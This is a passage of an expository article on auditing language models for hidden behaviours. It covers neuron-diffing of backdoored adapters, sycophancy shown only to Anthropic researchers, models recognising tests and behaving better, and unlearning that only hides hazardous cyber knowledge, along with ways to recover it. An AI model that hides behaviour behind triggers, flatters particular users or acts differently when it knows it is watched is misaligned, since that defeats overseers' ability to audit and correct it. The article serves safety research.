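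In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested an approach that needs no learned dictionary. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, gives the study's main figures.

The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 68 adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour and ten were clean controls. The auditor examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools.

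| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus pushing the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

One adapter made the model talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but all three audits with neuron readings found it.

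These results are better than those for SAEs in AuditBench, although the models and auditors differ too much for a direct comparison. The neurons were not learned under a sparsity penalty, so such a penalty cannot have made them misleading. However, the method needs a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, and someone still has to choose which of roughly 460,000 neurons to read. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than misalignment that develops gradually in ordinary training.

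### When an audit finds nothing

On the hardest AuditBench models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Suppose an auditor initially thinks that such a model is as likely as not to have a hidden behaviour, and one run finds nothing. If there is a behaviour, the chance of this result is 77.8%. If there is none, the chance is at most 100%. The probability of a hidden behaviour is then still at least

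$$\frac{0.778}{0.778+1}\approx 44\%.$$

Repeating an audit would help less than one might expect, because every run can miss the same behavior. Some AuditBench models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. None of the tools that examine internal activity helped the agent discover this. Having the model write many user messages exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the invented users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic. An auditor who relied on internal tools could have found nothing in run after run and become more confident each time that the model had no such behavior. For the auditor, this resembles Felsenstein's positively misleading case, though nobody has traced the tools' failure to sparsity.

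Developers make exclusion claims. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the heading "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". The argument under it draws on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training of the models in question and an alignment assessment. A claim with several independent lines of support is less vulnerable to an error in any one tool. One limitation the report lists is that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find than Anthropic expects.

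A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks, can also include evidence from the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports whether the model noticed that it was being tested. An investigator used interpretability tools to review each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts the score was 6 or higher, which means that the tools' readouts linked this awareness to a specific choice by the model. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%.

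A high score indicates that the state is present, and further experiments can confirm this. A score of 1 means that the state is "absent from the readouts", but it could still be present in the model. If a tool merges test awareness with another concept, or misses some forms of it, the 43% could be too high or too low. cheema's main objection is instead that the card gives little information about how much the awareness changes behaviour.

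### Has the knowledge gone?

The most detailed evidence on repair claims comes from unlearning, further training meant to delete hazardous knowledge. A common test, WMDP-cyber, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. A model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%, the same as guessing, and some unlearned models come close to that.

Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters A to D and compared how probable the model found the text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. 新智元 describes two ways in which the training had hidden the knowledge:

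- Some methods create something like a backdoor. Text about cybersecurity sets off a disturbance that scrambles the model's later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test seem to work like this.
- Other methods block the answer near the output. The right answer seems to form partway through the layers, and later ones push it down. Neurons that are active on all kinds of text become 3 to 50 times as active as before, or hundreds of times with one method.

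Interventions supported this account. In models from two unlearning methods, unlearning had shifted the internal activity on cybersecurity questions in a consistent direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions for which the model ranked the right answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state recovered some of the right answers.

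A search for the smallest explanation could mislead an auditor here. The smallest change that accounts for the low score may involve only those few dozen neurons. The auditor would be right to report that they suppress the answers, but wrong to conclude that the knowledge is gone. In Shone and Dunlap's companion study, removing one fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. So if a small edit seems to have deleted a whole field of knowledge, the auditor has reason to suspect that it only blocks access to that knowledge.

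An earlier experiment led to a similar conclusion without examining the model's internals. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had been trained to forget a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. Accuracy on the other facts, which could not be inferred from the retrained ones, returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains why output tests cannot show whether a model has lost knowledge. It treats a model as a backbone, which builds internal representations, and a decoder, which turns them into text. Making the decoder insensitive to a piece of knowledge can remove almost all trace of it from the output, but it doesn't change how much the representations contain, which depends only on the backbone. This argument is incomplete because a model may encode information that it never uses, but the restored answers show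 that at least some of the hidden knowledge remains usable.

Circuits can also guide the unlearning itself. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) uses a form of attribution patching to choose which parts of a model to edit. If the attribution scores miss a route to the knowledge, the edit will miss it too. The paper finds that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to 4 bits per weight. A likely reason is that 4 bits allow only 16 values, so rounding can undo a small change to a weight. The paper's own method does better on its measures, but the experiments use multiple-choice questions, and the paper does not claim to have solved knowledge removal.

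### How much do auditors rely on circuits?

Current audits rely very little on circuits. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda and colleagues say the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), judging them by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and would have learned faster by testing them on practical tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built on a few latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Results on unlearning were similarly poor. They also say that self-repair prevents causal experiments from giving clean results. They still value SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

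Their main example of a useful audit tool is a direction in a model's activity, found without an SAE or a circuit. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, partly because the model recognised the tests. Researchers derived a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%.

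Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms, but now prioritises work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. This includes monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Another is that investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted in a series of real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets.

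The tools now replacing circuits often produce text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activity vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The team checked its case studies with other methods, which matters because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, much as an SAE's does, and does not directly reward a faithful explanation. A short description can also leave things out, although nobody has shown that it fails in the same way as a sparse code.

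There appears to be no documented case of an audit reaching a false conclusion because its tools were biased towards explanations with few edges or few latents. The known mistakes have other causes. Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests, and the unlearning scores depended on a narrow answer format. In AuditBench, pushing models towards honesty made some of them confess to misalignment they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

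This is only mildly reassuring. Few audits depend on a circuit, so the error has had few chances to occur. In tests with model organisms, an auditor who names the planted behaviour succeeds even if the explanation behind the answer is incomplete. For a released model, nobody has a list of the true mechanisms to check the audit's findings against.

### What an auditor could report

For a presence claim, the most useful figure is how much the behaviour changes when the auditor alters the mechanism inside the intact model. A prediction about new prompts, like the one about long bracketed lists, would add to this evidence. If the claim relies on a latent, the auditor could also report how often the latent activates without the behaviour, and vice versa, on independently labelled examples.

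For an exclusion claim, the auditor could disable everything found so far and search again, using at least one method that does not share the first method's assumptions. The auditor could also remove components in combination and compare the circuit with rival circuits. It also helps to state how rare a remaining route would have to be to go undetected. If none of $n$ test prompts drawn independently from one source shows the behaviour, the auditor can be 95% confident that the behaviour's rate on prompts from that source is below about $3/n$, or 0.1% for 3,000 prompts. A backup route that operates on one prompt in 10,000 would go undetected in a 3,000-prompt test 74% of the time, and would still produce the behaviour about 100 times in a million prompts. The limit does not apply to prompts from other sources, such as those containing a deliberate trigger.

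For a repair claim, the auditor could report results from several attempts to bring the behaviour back:

- asking for the answer in another format, including by comparing the probabilities of full answers;
- retraining the model on some of the deleted facts and testing it on unrelated ones;
- compressing the model to 4 bits per weight;
- restoring the neurons or directions that the repair changed most.

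Running the same tests on a model that never learned the material would show how much of any recovery comes from new learning. Training a model without any knowledge of a whole field like cybersecurity is expensive, but a developer could train a model on a small set of invented facts, remove them with the same method, and compare the result with a model that never saw them.
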